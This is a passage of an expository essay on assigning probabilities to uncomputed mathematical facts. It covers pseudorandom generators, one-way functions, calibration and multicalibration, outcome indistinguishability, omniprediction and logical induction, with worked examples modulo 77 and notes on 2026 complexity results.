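Indistinguishability can still apply to fixed facts if somebody draws the question at random. Goldwasser and Micali asked whether a number is a square modulo n, where n is again the product of two large primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A number x is a square modulo n if some whole number squared leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n. Modulo 77, 23 is a square because 10² = 100 = 77 + 23, but 6 is not. Among the numbers that share no factor with n, a quick calculation, the Jacobi symbol, rules out half as non-squares. Exactly half of the rest are squares. For 77 this leaves 30 candidates, of which 15 are squares. If n has 600 digits, nobody knows a fast way to tell which of the remaining candidates are squares without factoring n,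 so a ticket on whether a randomly drawn candidate is a square seems worth half its prize.

Goldwasser and Micali also showed that a program with a small edge on random candidates could be used to decide every candidate. Suppose a program is correct on 51% of the candidates for some n. We can decide a particular x by multiplying it by the square of a random number, which does not change the answer, and half the time also by −1, which reverses it. The result is a random candidate whose answer reveals the answer for x. After 100,000 attempts, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a billion. So if no fast program can decide every x for this n, none can beat a coin by even one percentage point on a random x. But the ticket's price is right only when x is drawn at random. A ticket on x = 4 is worth its full prize, because 4 is 2².

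Neither standard implies the other. A generator can be pseudorandom even if none of the infinite sequences it produces is stochastic. For every seed of the squaring generator, some selection rule has that seed built in and can run the generator to pick out the ones, even if the owner keeps the seed secret. But if factoring is hard, the output over random seeds passes every efficient test. A cryptographic tester has to choose the test before the seed is drawn, so the chance of building in the right 1,000-bit seed is one in 2^1000. To judge stochasticity, we fix the sequence first and then consider every selection rule. Kamke's objection to von Mises also fixed the sequence before choosing the rule, but the rule had an infinite list of positions built in instead of a short seed.

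Which order suits a ticket seller depends on whether the customers know the seed. If the seed is secret, the seller is safe because nobody can find the winning rule, even though one exists. Customers will use that rule if the seed is public. Pi has no secret seed, so a seller who prices tickets on its digits is protected only by how long the digits take to calculate.

For a sequence that is stochastic but easy to tell from coin tosses, take one of Ville's. His theorem gives, for any time limit, a stochastic sequence in which ones never trail zeros. A tester only has to keep count. The sequence passes at every length, whereas m fair tosses (for even m) pass with probability

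C(m, m/2) / 2^m ≈ √(2/(πm)),

where C(m, m/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the m positions. This is 8% for 100 tosses and about 0.8% for 10,000, so at 10,000 tosses the test's advantage is over 99%.

The test also shows how much a gambler can win from the failure. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if ones never fall behind zeros in the next 10,000 entries. A gambler can reproduce its payoff by betting on the entries one at a time, which at fair odds takes a starting stake of 0.8 cents. On Ville's sequence, this strategy turns $1 into $125 over 10,000 entries and about $1,250 over a million. The gains grow only with the square root of the length, consistent with the earlier finding that a stochastic sequence never allows winnings at a fixed exponential rate.

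Ville's sequence is a single sequence, so as a source it would have failed the first-bit test anyway. But a source can fail even if it produces a different stochastic sequence each time, as the coin with the fading bias does with probability one. After a million tosses of this coin, ones lead by about 42,000. The test "accept if ones lead by more than 20,000" therefore accepts nearly every string from it and practically none from a fair coin.

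A pseudorandom source cannot have such a slow drift. In fair tosses, the chance that the share of ones among the first N entries picked by an efficient selection rule differs from a half by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²), or about four in a billion for N = 100,000 and ε = 0.01. An efficient test can check for such a deviation, so a generator's output must show it about as rarely. This gives a seller a guarantee about a finite number of tickets, which stochasticity never does. But "negligible" also describes only what happens as k grows. Goldwasser warns that a function can meet the cryptographers' definition and still be feasible to break at 512 bits. A seller therefore needs to know how many steps a customer would need to break the generator at the seed length in use.

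The fourth and fifth differences are connected. The slow construction of a stochastic sequence needs no unproved assumption, but a generator whose testers can run longer than it does depends on the seed being hard to find. If P = NP, then whenever a program can check solutions to a problem in polynomial time, another can find them in polynomial time, and no such generator is safe. Given a 2,000-bit string, a tester could quickly determine whether any 1,000-bit seed produces it, because a proposed seed is easy to check. Every string from the generator has such a seed, while a string of coin tosses has one with probability at most 2^−1000. A proof that pseudorandom generators exist would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

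### One-way functions, betting and compression

Cryptographers base generators on **one-way functions**. A fast program can compute such a function f, but any fast program given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that value. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Multiplying two arbitrary numbers is too easy to undo, since an even product can be split into 2 and its half. One-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do.

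One of the steps from one-way functions to generators produces an uncomputed fact that should be given probability one half. For a one-way function f and a random input x, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proposed drawing a random string r as long as x, publishing r and f(x), and asking whether the number of positions at which x and r both have a 1 is odd. For x = 1011 and r = 0110 there is one such position, so the answer is yes. If no two inputs give the same output, r and f(x) determine the answer. Yet Goldreich and Levin proved that any fast program that guessed it noticeably better than a coin toss could be turned into one that inverts f.

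Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024), in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, connect one-way functions with gamblers who bet on infinite sequences. They use a version of the martingale called an s-gale, which satisfies

d(w) = (d(w0) + d(w1)) / 2^s.

The bets are fair when s = 1 and worse than fair when s is smaller. At s = 1/2, a gambler who knows the next bit multiplies the capital by 1.41 instead of 2, and one who divides the capital evenly between the two outcomes keeps 71% of it. The polynomial-time dimension of a sequence is the lowest value of s above which some polynomial-time gambler can increase the capital without limit. If every second bit is 0 and nobody can predict the others, two successive bets multiply the capital by 2^s × 2^(s−1) = 2^(2s−1). This exceeds 1 only if s is above 1/2, so the dimension is 1/2.

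The same sequence also compresses to half its length, since a program only has to store the unpredictable bits. Betting and compression give the same number for every sequence if there is no time limit, if memory is limited to a polynomial amount, or if the gamblers are finite automata. John Hitchcock and N. V. Vinodchandran asked in 2004 whether they also agree in polynomial time. Nandakumar and colleagues proved that they don't if one-way functions exist. A polynomial-time program can then rebuild some sequences from very short descriptions, although betting on them goes little better than betting on coin tosses. The gap between the two numbers can be arbitrarily close to 1.

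These sequences come from generators. Someone who has the seeds can store them instead of the sequence and run the generator again, but the gambler sees only the output. If the seeds are 1% as long as the output, the sequence compresses to about 1% of its length.

Nandakumar and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a fast program with short seeds produces sequences that have a gap of this kind with probability one, then some functions are hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, though possibly not for every length.

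A short program can print any list of computed facts, but a short description need not help gamblers who have a time limit. This weakens the argument that mathematical facts should not be given probabilities because they compress well, whereas Kolmogorov–Loveland stochastic sequences hardly compress. The earlier argument about stakes shows that if a gambler's capital keeps reaching exponential levels, the gambler must have found a bias that a selection rule of similar speed could also find. A sequence that is stochastic with frequency 1/2 for every polynomial time limit therefore has polynomial-time dimension 1, however short the program that computes it. This result needs no assumption about one-way functions.

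### The assumptions in December 2026

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that P versus NP remains open and that nobody has a good approach to it. Even a proof that P ≠ NP might not be enough for cryptography. It would show that every fast program fails on some instances of certain problems, whereas a one-way function must be hard to invert on nearly all random inputs. In 2002 Goldwasser called the link between these worst-case and average-case kinds of hardness perhaps the most interesting problem in the field.

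On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both have many more terms for larger tables, but a polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant. Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n table needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) such operations for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial (Fortnow, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and the best known method takes about 2^n operations.

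The proof covers only calculations built from additions and multiplications. Fortnow points out that these may be much weaker than ordinary programs, which can also inspect individual bits, so the proof does not show that any generator is safe.

A result from October had gone the other way. Since 1999 many researchers had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, that every program for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. 3-SAT asks whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, so the algorithm is still far from polynomial.

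The algorithm does not rule out generators that need to resist only polynomial-time tests, but it does rule out some stronger claims of security. It also speeds up the search for any solution that a standard machine can check in linear time, such as the seed of a linear-time generator. So for any fixed a > 0, no linear-time generator can resist all tests with running time 2^(ak), where k is the length of the seed. Slower generators may still resist them.

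Experts disagree about how soon P versus NP will be solved. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof by people or machines. Scott Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the October refutation, then rose to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far".

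One candidate one-way function can fail even if others are sound. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points behind newer encryption standards. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one paper describes a quantum attack that would take far more than 2^1000 operations, and that the other three support the security of lattice encryption. A panel of cryptographers found no new attack by conventional computers.

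Two days later three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December, Zvi (2026) reported in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the discoveries came from both OpenAI and Anthropic, were still unpublished, and were separate from the lattice papers.

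Half the payout is the right price for a ticket on whether a random x is a square modulo n only if factoring n is hard. Anyone who could factor n would know which tickets to buy. A large enough quantum computer could factor n in polynomial time, using an algorithm Peter Shor found in 1994, so the price is right only while no buyer has such a computer.

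## From 1982: forecasts that stay calibrated on every selected subsequence

A stochastic sequence has a single frequency, so every ticket on it costs the same. Many lists of facts need prices that vary. About one whole number in 23 is prime near 10^10, but only about one in 230 near 10^100. The limiting frequency of primes is 0, so a single price for every ticket would be 0. Weather forecasters avoid this problem by giving each day its own probability of rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the British statistician Philip Dawid examined how such forecasts could be checked against what happens, even though each concerns a different event.

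### Selecting the days

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and so on. Someone who knows only the average can be calibrated. Suppose each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 2/3. In the long run half of all days are wet, so a forecaster who says "50%" every day is calibrated, but misses that a wet day is followed by another wet day two-thirds of the time.

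Dawid therefore brought in selection rules, which here pick days and may use the forecasts as well as the earlier weather. Let xi be 1 if day i is wet and 0 if it is dry, let πi be the forecast, and let di be 1 if the rule includes the day and 0 if not. If the rule includes infinitely many days, then

(d1(x1 − π1) + ... + dn(xn − πn)) / (d1 + ... + dn)

must approach zero. The rule "days after a wet day" catches the forecaster who always says 50%, because two-thirds of those days are wet. A forecaster who says 2/3 after a wet day and 1/3 after a dry one passes.

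In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004), Dawid calls forecasts computably calibrated if they pass this test for every computable rule. When every forecast is the same number p, this is Church's condition. Dawid's standard extends stochasticity to lists whose probabilities change from entry to entry.

A consistent Bayesian is certain of passing the calibration test. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected gap between outcome and forecast is zero each day, whatever has happened before, so the average gap over a long selection tends to zero. Dawid proved this in 1982 and found it disturbing. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's top temperature, and over many years 80% of the temperatures exceed it. The sensible response is to adjust the forecasts, but a forecaster who sticks to the original probabilities has to treat the record as bad luck.

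### When two forecasters must agree

Dawid proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) that if two computable forecasters both pass on the same sequence, the difference between their forecasts shrinks to zero. To see why, suppose one forecaster's probability is at least ten percentage points above the other's on infinitely many days. A rule can run both programs and pick those days. The average forecasts on those days also differ by at least ten points, so the share of wet days cannot approach both averages, and at least one forecaster fails.

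Dawid suggested that the agreed values could count as the objectively correct forecasts for that sequence. They are correct only relative to some body of information, since the agreed values may differ when forecasters and rules can also use barometer readings. Dawid saw no conflict with determinism. Someone with enough information might forecast only zeros and ones, while the correct forecasts for everyone else stay between zero and one.

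The theorem unfortunately rules out giving each uncomputed digit of pi a one-in-ten probability of being seven, as Church's definition did. A program that computes the digits can forecast 1 for every seven and 0 for every other digit. It is never wrong, so it passes under every selection rule, and the forecasts of any other computable forecaster that passes must converge to the program's.

With a time limit on the selection rules, a constant forecast of 1/2 can be calibrated even for a computable sequence. Take a t(n)-stochastic sequence with frequency 1/2 that a slower program can compute. A forecaster who always says 1/2 passes against all t(n)-time rules. So does the slow program, which gets every entry right, although the two forecasts always differ by 1/2. Dawid's proof that calibrated forecasts must agree in the limit does not apply to this pair, because a rule that compared them would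 have to run the slow program. It does apply to any two forecasters that a rule can run within its time limit. Reasoners with similar resources can therefore have at most one calibrated answer in the limit, which gives "the right probability" a fairly definite meaning for an uncomputed fact.

But the phrase still overstates the result. Agreement in the limit does not constrain the forecast for any particular digit. It also limits only the difference between forecasts, not their ratio, which matters for rare events. If a coin's chance of a one on toss n is 1/ln n, roughly the rate at which primes occur, then forecasts of 1/ln n, 2/ln n and 0 all pass with probability one, because the forecasts and the frequencies all shrink to zero. Yet someone who pays 2/ln n on each toss for a ticket worth $1 if the toss is a one pays twice the ticket's expected value, and loses about $78,600 over the first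 million tosses.

A gambler who can vary the stakes would exploit such prices without limit. Dawid described a stricter standard in which an opponent bets against the forecaster at the stated probabilities, and Vovk and Shen developed it in detail in *Prequential Randomness*. They point out that Dawid's original standard is open to Ville's objection because it relies on selection rules. The betting version uses the martingale equation with a price p that changes at every step. If the forecaster is computable and the gambler's winnings only have to be confirmable eventually, this version amounts to Martin-Löf randomness relative to the forecasts.

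### Sequences that contradict the forecast

In 1982 Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that a consistent forecaster could stay calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out by imagining a Nature that looks up each forecast and sets the real chance of rain to a different value. Dawid's comment on that paper gave a deterministic version, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

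Suppose the forecaster says (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r wet days out of n, a classic formula for learning an unknown frequency.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Weather | dry | wet | dry | wet | dry | wet |

Half the days are wet and the average forecast approaches 50%, so the forecaster is calibrated overall. But it rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no day with a forecast of 50%. Suppose a ticket paying $1 if it rains is priced at each day's forecast. A customer who buys one whenever the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sells one, makes at least 50 cents a day.

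Another program could predict this alternating weather perfectly. In general, a sequence that contradicts a program takes only slightly longer to compute than the program's forecasts, so a somewhat slower program can always predict it. But Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails. Dawid replied that any computable Bayesian gives the set of these sequences a probability of zero. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, answered that such sequences are typical by a standard topological measure of size.

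In Belot's proof, two players take turns extending a sequence. The second player contradicts the forecaster at every entry until the average error, on either the high or the low forecasts, is at least 25 percentage points. A turn three times as long as the sequence so far is always enough. The second player can do this on every turn, whatever the first player does, so errors this large keep recurring.

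Lists of uncomputed facts can still be forecast, because the program that computes the answers is calibrated on them. But a slower program can play the second player against all the forecasters that run within a given time limit, taking them in turn and returning to each infinitely often. Although the resulting list is computable, none of those forecasters is calibrated on it, so the standard gives a reasoner bound by that limit no probability it could use for that list.

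One reply is to let the forecaster randomise. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra treated forecasting as a game that Nature wins if the forecaster may not randomise. They showed that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated on any sequence. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, extended this result to any countable collection of subsequences. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, extended it to any given set of betting strategies.

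For example, suppose the forecaster faces the customer who beat the formula above, and tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. Nature has to settle the weather without seeing the toss. If it rains, the customer makes 51 cents by buying at 49 or loses 49 cents by selling at 51. If it stays dry, the customer loses 49 cents by buying or makes 51 cents by selling. The customer's average gain is one cent either way, and forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% would cut it to a tenth of a cent. Vovk and Shafer add that no real instrument could apply a test that depends on whether a forecast is just above or just below 50%. If the customer's bets have to change continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can win without randomising.

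These forecasts lose some of their meaning because they pass whatever happens. Vovk and Shafer therefore suggest calling them "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future". The forecaster also has to know the customers' strategies and run them, which takes more computing time than the customers use. With that much time, a seller of tickets on pi could learn the digits from the customers' bets.

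The other reply seems better for most mathematics. The 10^100th digit of pi is the same whatever anyone forecasts, whereas the contrary sequence is constructed from the forecasts. But this reply doesn't cover statements about the forecaster's own output or facts that depend on the agent's own choice, which can also be uncomputed facts.

### Groups in place of rules

In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed a similar standard, **multicalibration**, for a different reason. They worried that a program that predicts, say, whether people will repay loans might be calibrated overall but not for some minority. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap.

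For example, 60 of the numbers from 1 to 76 share no factor with 77. A forecaster who ignores the Jacobi symbol, a quick check that rules out many non-squares, gives each of them a 25% chance of being a square modulo 77.

| Group | Numbers | Squares | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 15 | 25% | 25% |
| Not ruled out by the symbol | 30 | 15 | 50% | 25% |
| Ruled out by the symbol | 30 | 0 | 0% | 25% |

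The forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, but either of the smaller groups exposes them. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, state the condition as a formula. Let g(x) be 1 if x is a square and 0 otherwise, let h(x) be the forecast, and let f(x) be 1 if x belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. For every group f and every forecast value v,

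|E[f(x) · (g(x) − h(x)) | h(x) = v]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over randomly drawn x. For the numbers that the symbol does not rule out, the left side is (15 × 0.75 − 15 × 0.25)/60 = 0.125. A forecaster who says 50% for these numbers and 0% for the rest brings it down to zero.

A group whose members a fast program can recognise serves as a selection rule, because both sort facts by what a limited procedure can tell about them in advance. Unlike Dawid's standard, multicalibration doesn't need the facts to be ordered, but it does need a way of drawing them at random. It also allows wrong forecasts on very small groups. If n has 600 digits, the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on make up only about one in 10^300 of the numbers below n, so the condition allows a forecast of 50% for all the candidates among them, although every one is a square. Dawid's rules can select entries arbitrarily sparsely,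 provided they never stop selecting.

A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only the average forecast in each group to be right. Someone could guess which 15 of the 30 candidates are squares and forecast 100% for those and 0% for the rest. The average is 50%, as it should be, but the individual forecasts may be worthless.

For any population of facts and any collection of groups, there are approximately multicalibrated forecasts that a program can produce with little more work than it takes to recognise the groups. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan describe them as dividing the population into at most a constant times 1/ε lists. Within each list that isn't too small, knowing which groups a fact belongs to doesn't help distinguish the facts from tosses of a single coin with the right bias. This partly solves the reference-class problem, because the forecaster no longer has to be given a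 suitable list. But somebody still has to estimate the frequencies from cases already computed, and finding the division may be hard.

In a 2022 paper on fairness and randomness in machine learning, Rabanus Derr and Robert Williamson traced the connection back to von Mises. A common fairness criterion requires a program's decisions to be statistically independent of, for example, an applicant's sex. In von Mises's terms, selecting only the women must not change the frequency of each decision. Derr and Williamson concluded that randomness and fairness are both relative to a choice of groups, and that neither has a universal form. Their reading fits the case where the frequency is the same in every group. Multicalibration allows the frequencies to differ between groups, as they must for the numbers modulo 77, as long as the forecasts match them.

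### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turned this into the kind of comparison that cryptographers make between two sources. A tester receives a randomly drawn case x together with an outcome. The outcome is either the real one or the result of tossing a coin whose bias is the forecast for x. The forecasts are **outcome indistinguishable** if, for every test A in a chosen class,

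|Pr[A accepts x with its real outcome] − Pr[A accepts x with a simulated outcome]| ≤ ε.

A forecaster who gives every number x modulo 77 a 25% chance of being a square fails the test that accepts when the Jacobi symbol rules out x as a square but the outcome is "square". The test never accepts a real outcome, but it accepts one in eight outcomes simulated from the forecast.

Dwork and colleagues allow the real outcomes to be deterministic. If half the facts are true and half are false, and no efficient observer can tell which are which noticeably better than chance, then 1/2 for every fact is the best forecast available to anyone with limited computing power. This is close to what the ticket buyer wanted for uncomputed facts. Their framework also extends computational indistinguishability beyond fair coins, since each fact can have its own probability.

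The standard has four levels, which differ in how much the tester may learn about the predictor. Dwork and colleagues illustrate them with a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival.

- With **no access**, the board sees only patients' files and outcomes. This level is equivalent to multiaccuracy.
- With **sample access**, it also sees the forecast for each patient in the sample. This is equivalent to multicalibration.
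- With **oracle access**, it can ask for forecasts for any other patients, real or invented.
- With **code access**, it can read the program.

Asking for forecasts on other cases can reveal errors that don't show up in the sample. When n is a product of two primes of the kind used earlier, exactly one of x and −x is a square for every candidate x. Suppose a predictor gives each of 600 candidates a 60% chance of being a square, and 360 of them are squares, which matches the forecast. For 300 of these candidates, it also gives −x a 60% chance. These 300 are made up of complete pairs, x and −x, so only 150 of them are squares. A tester who can ask for the forecast for −x will find these 300 and see that their forecast should be 50%. With sample access alone, the tester may have no way to pick them out.

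Predictors that withstand this kind of querying are much larger. For tests that are circuits with s logic gates, a predictor with about s/ε² gates is enough under sample access, however complicated the facts are. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 gates for tests with 1,000 gates and a tolerance of ten percentage points. With oracle access and q queries per test, the general construction needs s · q^(O(1/ε²)) gates. At the same tolerance, even two queries per test multiply the size by something like 2^100. Dwork and colleagues also proved, under plausible assumptions about complexity, that no construction at the two highest levels can keep the size polynomial in both s and 1/ε.

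Even the predictors that need less computation cannot be much faster than the tests. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, showed that outcome indistinguishability has no counterpart to a pseudorandom generator, because no small predictor can pass all polynomial-sized tests for every population of facts. In this respect it is closer to time-bounded stochasticity, whose sequences take longer to compute than the rules take to run.

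### Good decisions without good prices

Instead of requiring calibration, one can ask only that forecasts lead to good decisions. An omnipredictor does at least as well as every rival in some class, up to a small tolerance, for every way of scoring errors in some family. The known methods for building one mostly relied on multicalibration or a related condition. On 7 October 2026, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor needs none of these conditions, and that even its average forecast can differ from the average outcome.

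The argument is easy to follow for numbers modulo a large n. Suppose the rivals can do no better than chance at recognising squares among the candidates. Then forecasting 50% for every candidate does about as well as any rival. Moving some forecasts closer to the truth can only help, so suppose the predictor assigns 100% to the squares and leaves the others at 50%. It is still an omnipredictor, but its average forecast is 75% when only half the candidates are squares. If a ticket seller used these forecasts as prices, any customer who could also sell tickets could ruin the seller by selling back tickets priced at 50 cents, all of which are worthless.

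A stricter condition, loss outcome indistinguishability, rules this out. It requires the predictor's advantage over each rival to stay nearly the same when outcomes simulated from the predictor's forecasts replace the real ones. A rival who forecasts 0 for every candidate has an average Brier penalty of 0.5 on the real outcomes but 0.75 on the simulated ones. The predictor's own penalty is 0.125 on both, so its advantage changes by 0.25. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the scoring rules, loss outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to a form of calibration combined with multiaccuracy.

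They also report a 2026 result by Isaac Gibbs and Ryan Tibshirani on how many solved cases a program must learn from. With the usual measure of calibration error, both multicalibration and calibration combined with multiaccuracy need more cases than omniprediction does. But Casacuberta and colleagues note that a program can meet the stricter condition from as few cases as possible with a weaker measure that is still strong enough for the common scoring rules.

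## 2015 and 2016: algorithms that learn probabilities for mathematical sentences

Multicalibrated forecasts cover one population of similar facts, such as the numbers modulo n. In 2015 a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of safe AI, wanted a program that could give any mathematical sentence a probability by a deadline. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) set a minimum requirement for such programs in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* and built one that meets it.

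### The Benford test

The requirement concerns the sentences "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Arrow notation is a short way to write very large numbers. 3↑¹3 is 3 to the power 3, or 27. 3↑²3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑³3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit of 3↑³3.

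All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which says that the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For d = 1 this is about 0.301, and six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1. A program passes the Benford test if it keeps to its time limit and its probabilities for the sentences approach 0.301 as n grows. If N is a sentence's position in a list of all sentences, the program may have 3↑ᵏN steps for some fixed k, but n eventually outgrows any k, and the program soon lacks the time to multiply the numbers out.

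The answer 0.301 is sensible only because nobody knows a shortcut to the first digit. There is a shortcut to the last digit, which is always 7 because the last digits of the powers of 3 repeat 3, 9, 7, 1 and the exponents here always leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

A program could pass by having 0.301 built in, so Garrabrant and colleagues generalised the test to every list of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin.

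### Irreducible patterns

Number all the sentences of set theory φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on. Let S be an infinite set of these numbers such that the axioms prove or disprove φN for every N in S, and a program can tell within T(N) steps whether N is in S. Then S is an **irreducible pattern** with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every program W and every m ≥ 3,

|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

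Here W is a selection rule that has T(N) steps to decide whether to pick N, k(W) is its length in bits, and r(m, W) is the share of true sentences among the first m that it picks from S. The condition applies only if W picks at least m sentences from S.

The last factor comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. Under this law, the share of heads in m tosses of a coin with probability p of heads keeps straying from p by up to about √(2p(1 − p) ln ln m / m). A bound that shrank any faster would rule out real coin tosses. If c · k(W) is 1, the bound allows a gap of 1.5 percentage points after 10,000 picks and 0.16 percentage points after a million.

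Longer programs get more leeway because there are more of them, and some will fit the tosses by luck. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this leeway is enough. For any small ε, one can choose c so that real tosses break the bound for a given program of 8 to 15 bits with probability at most ε⁸. There are fewer than 2¹⁶ such programs, so the tosses break the bound for at least one of them with probability at most (4ε)⁸, which is about 7 in a trillion for ε = 1/100.

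An irreducible pattern is thus a time-bounded stochastic list with a stated rate of convergence, tested by weaker rules. The rules are weaker because W takes only N as input, and so can use only the sentence itself, while the earlier selection rules could also use the truth values of previous entries. A list on which each truth value repeats the last with probability 2/3, like the weather in the earlier example, passes with probability one, although a rule that used previous truth values would reveal the bias. This matters little for lists like the Benford sentences, because the previous truth value is also too hard to compute in the time allowed.

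Garrabrant and colleagues believed that any reasonable definition taken from the theory of algorithmic randomness would imply theirs. Stochasticity doesn't, because it sets no rate of convergence. The earlier coin with a fading bias produces stochastic sequences, but its bias shrinks too slowly to satisfy their definition for any c.

A milder form of Ville's objection still applies. Suppose toss n comes up one with probability ½ + ½√(ln ln n / n). Then, with probability one, the tosses satisfy the bound for a large enough c, yet from some point on the running count of ones never drops below the count of zeros. Someone who bet $1 on a one at every toss would win about $3,100 on average over a million tosses, or 0.3 cents per bet.

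### Probability, pattern and challenger

To find a probability for φN, the algorithm tries P = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each P it considers pairs of programs, X and Y, that are shorter than log N bits and accept N within T(N) steps. X proposes a list to which the sentence belongs, and Y is a challenger that picks some of the sentences on that list, including φN. The algorithm goes through the sentences that both accept, in order, until it meets one that it cannot prove or disprove within T(N) steps. If it has settled Q sentences by then and a share F of them are true, the pair's score is

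max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ),

where K is the length of a program in bits. A high score counts against P. Each challenger faces the X that gives the lowest score, and the algorithm judges P by the challenger that does best against it. It returns the P with the lowest result.

This search deals with the reference-class problem, in which a sentence lies in several lists at once. Suppose one list contains only the Benford sentences, and a longer list also contains every sentence "the last digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 7". If the Benford sentences behave as expected, about 30% of the first list is true and about 65% of the longer one. A Benford sentence is on both lists. If P is 0.65 for that sentence, the challenger can select only the Benford sentences from whatever list X supplies, and about 30% of those are true because the pattern is irreducible. If P is 0.30, X can supply the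 Benford list, and about 30% of the sentences any challenger selects from it are true. The search therefore gives the sentence a probability of 0.30.

The general proof has the same two parts. Two irreducible patterns that share infinitely many sentences must also have the same probability, because each can serve as a selection rule on the other.

The algorithm can take a long time to reject a wrong probability. If the programs for both lists have 20 bits, every score is at least 20, and 0.65 scores worse than 0.30 only after the algorithm has settled about 3.5 million Benford sentences. In practice it would settle only the first two, which concern the first digits of 27 and 7,625,597,484,987 (2 and 7), and would not get past the third. The theorem about the algorithm concerns a limit that no computer will approach, whereas people reach 0.301 by reasoning about powers of 3 in general.

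The running time is at most a constant times T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N). There are about N probabilities to try, up to N programs in each role and up to N sentences to count. Each simulation takes about T(N) log T(N) steps. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10³⁴ strings of 20 symbols, so even for a short sentence N⁴ may be around 10¹³⁶.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether a program could pass the generalised test and also settle on probabilities that obey the usual laws. The program could not obey them from the start, because that would require logical omniscience. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) proposed working with approximations instead.

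Later that year, in *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues derived both kinds of good behaviour from a single condition on prices. Each sentence has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. On day n, a market posts a price for every ticket, and a theorem prover adds to the set of proved sentences. A trader is a program that runs in time polynomial in n and outputs a rule for how many of each ticket to buy or sell that day. The rule must be a continuous function of the prices so far.

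Many tickets never pay out, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a **logical inductor** if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one ticket a day. The trader would risk only the money spent before the proof appeared, and would gain 50 cents every day after that.

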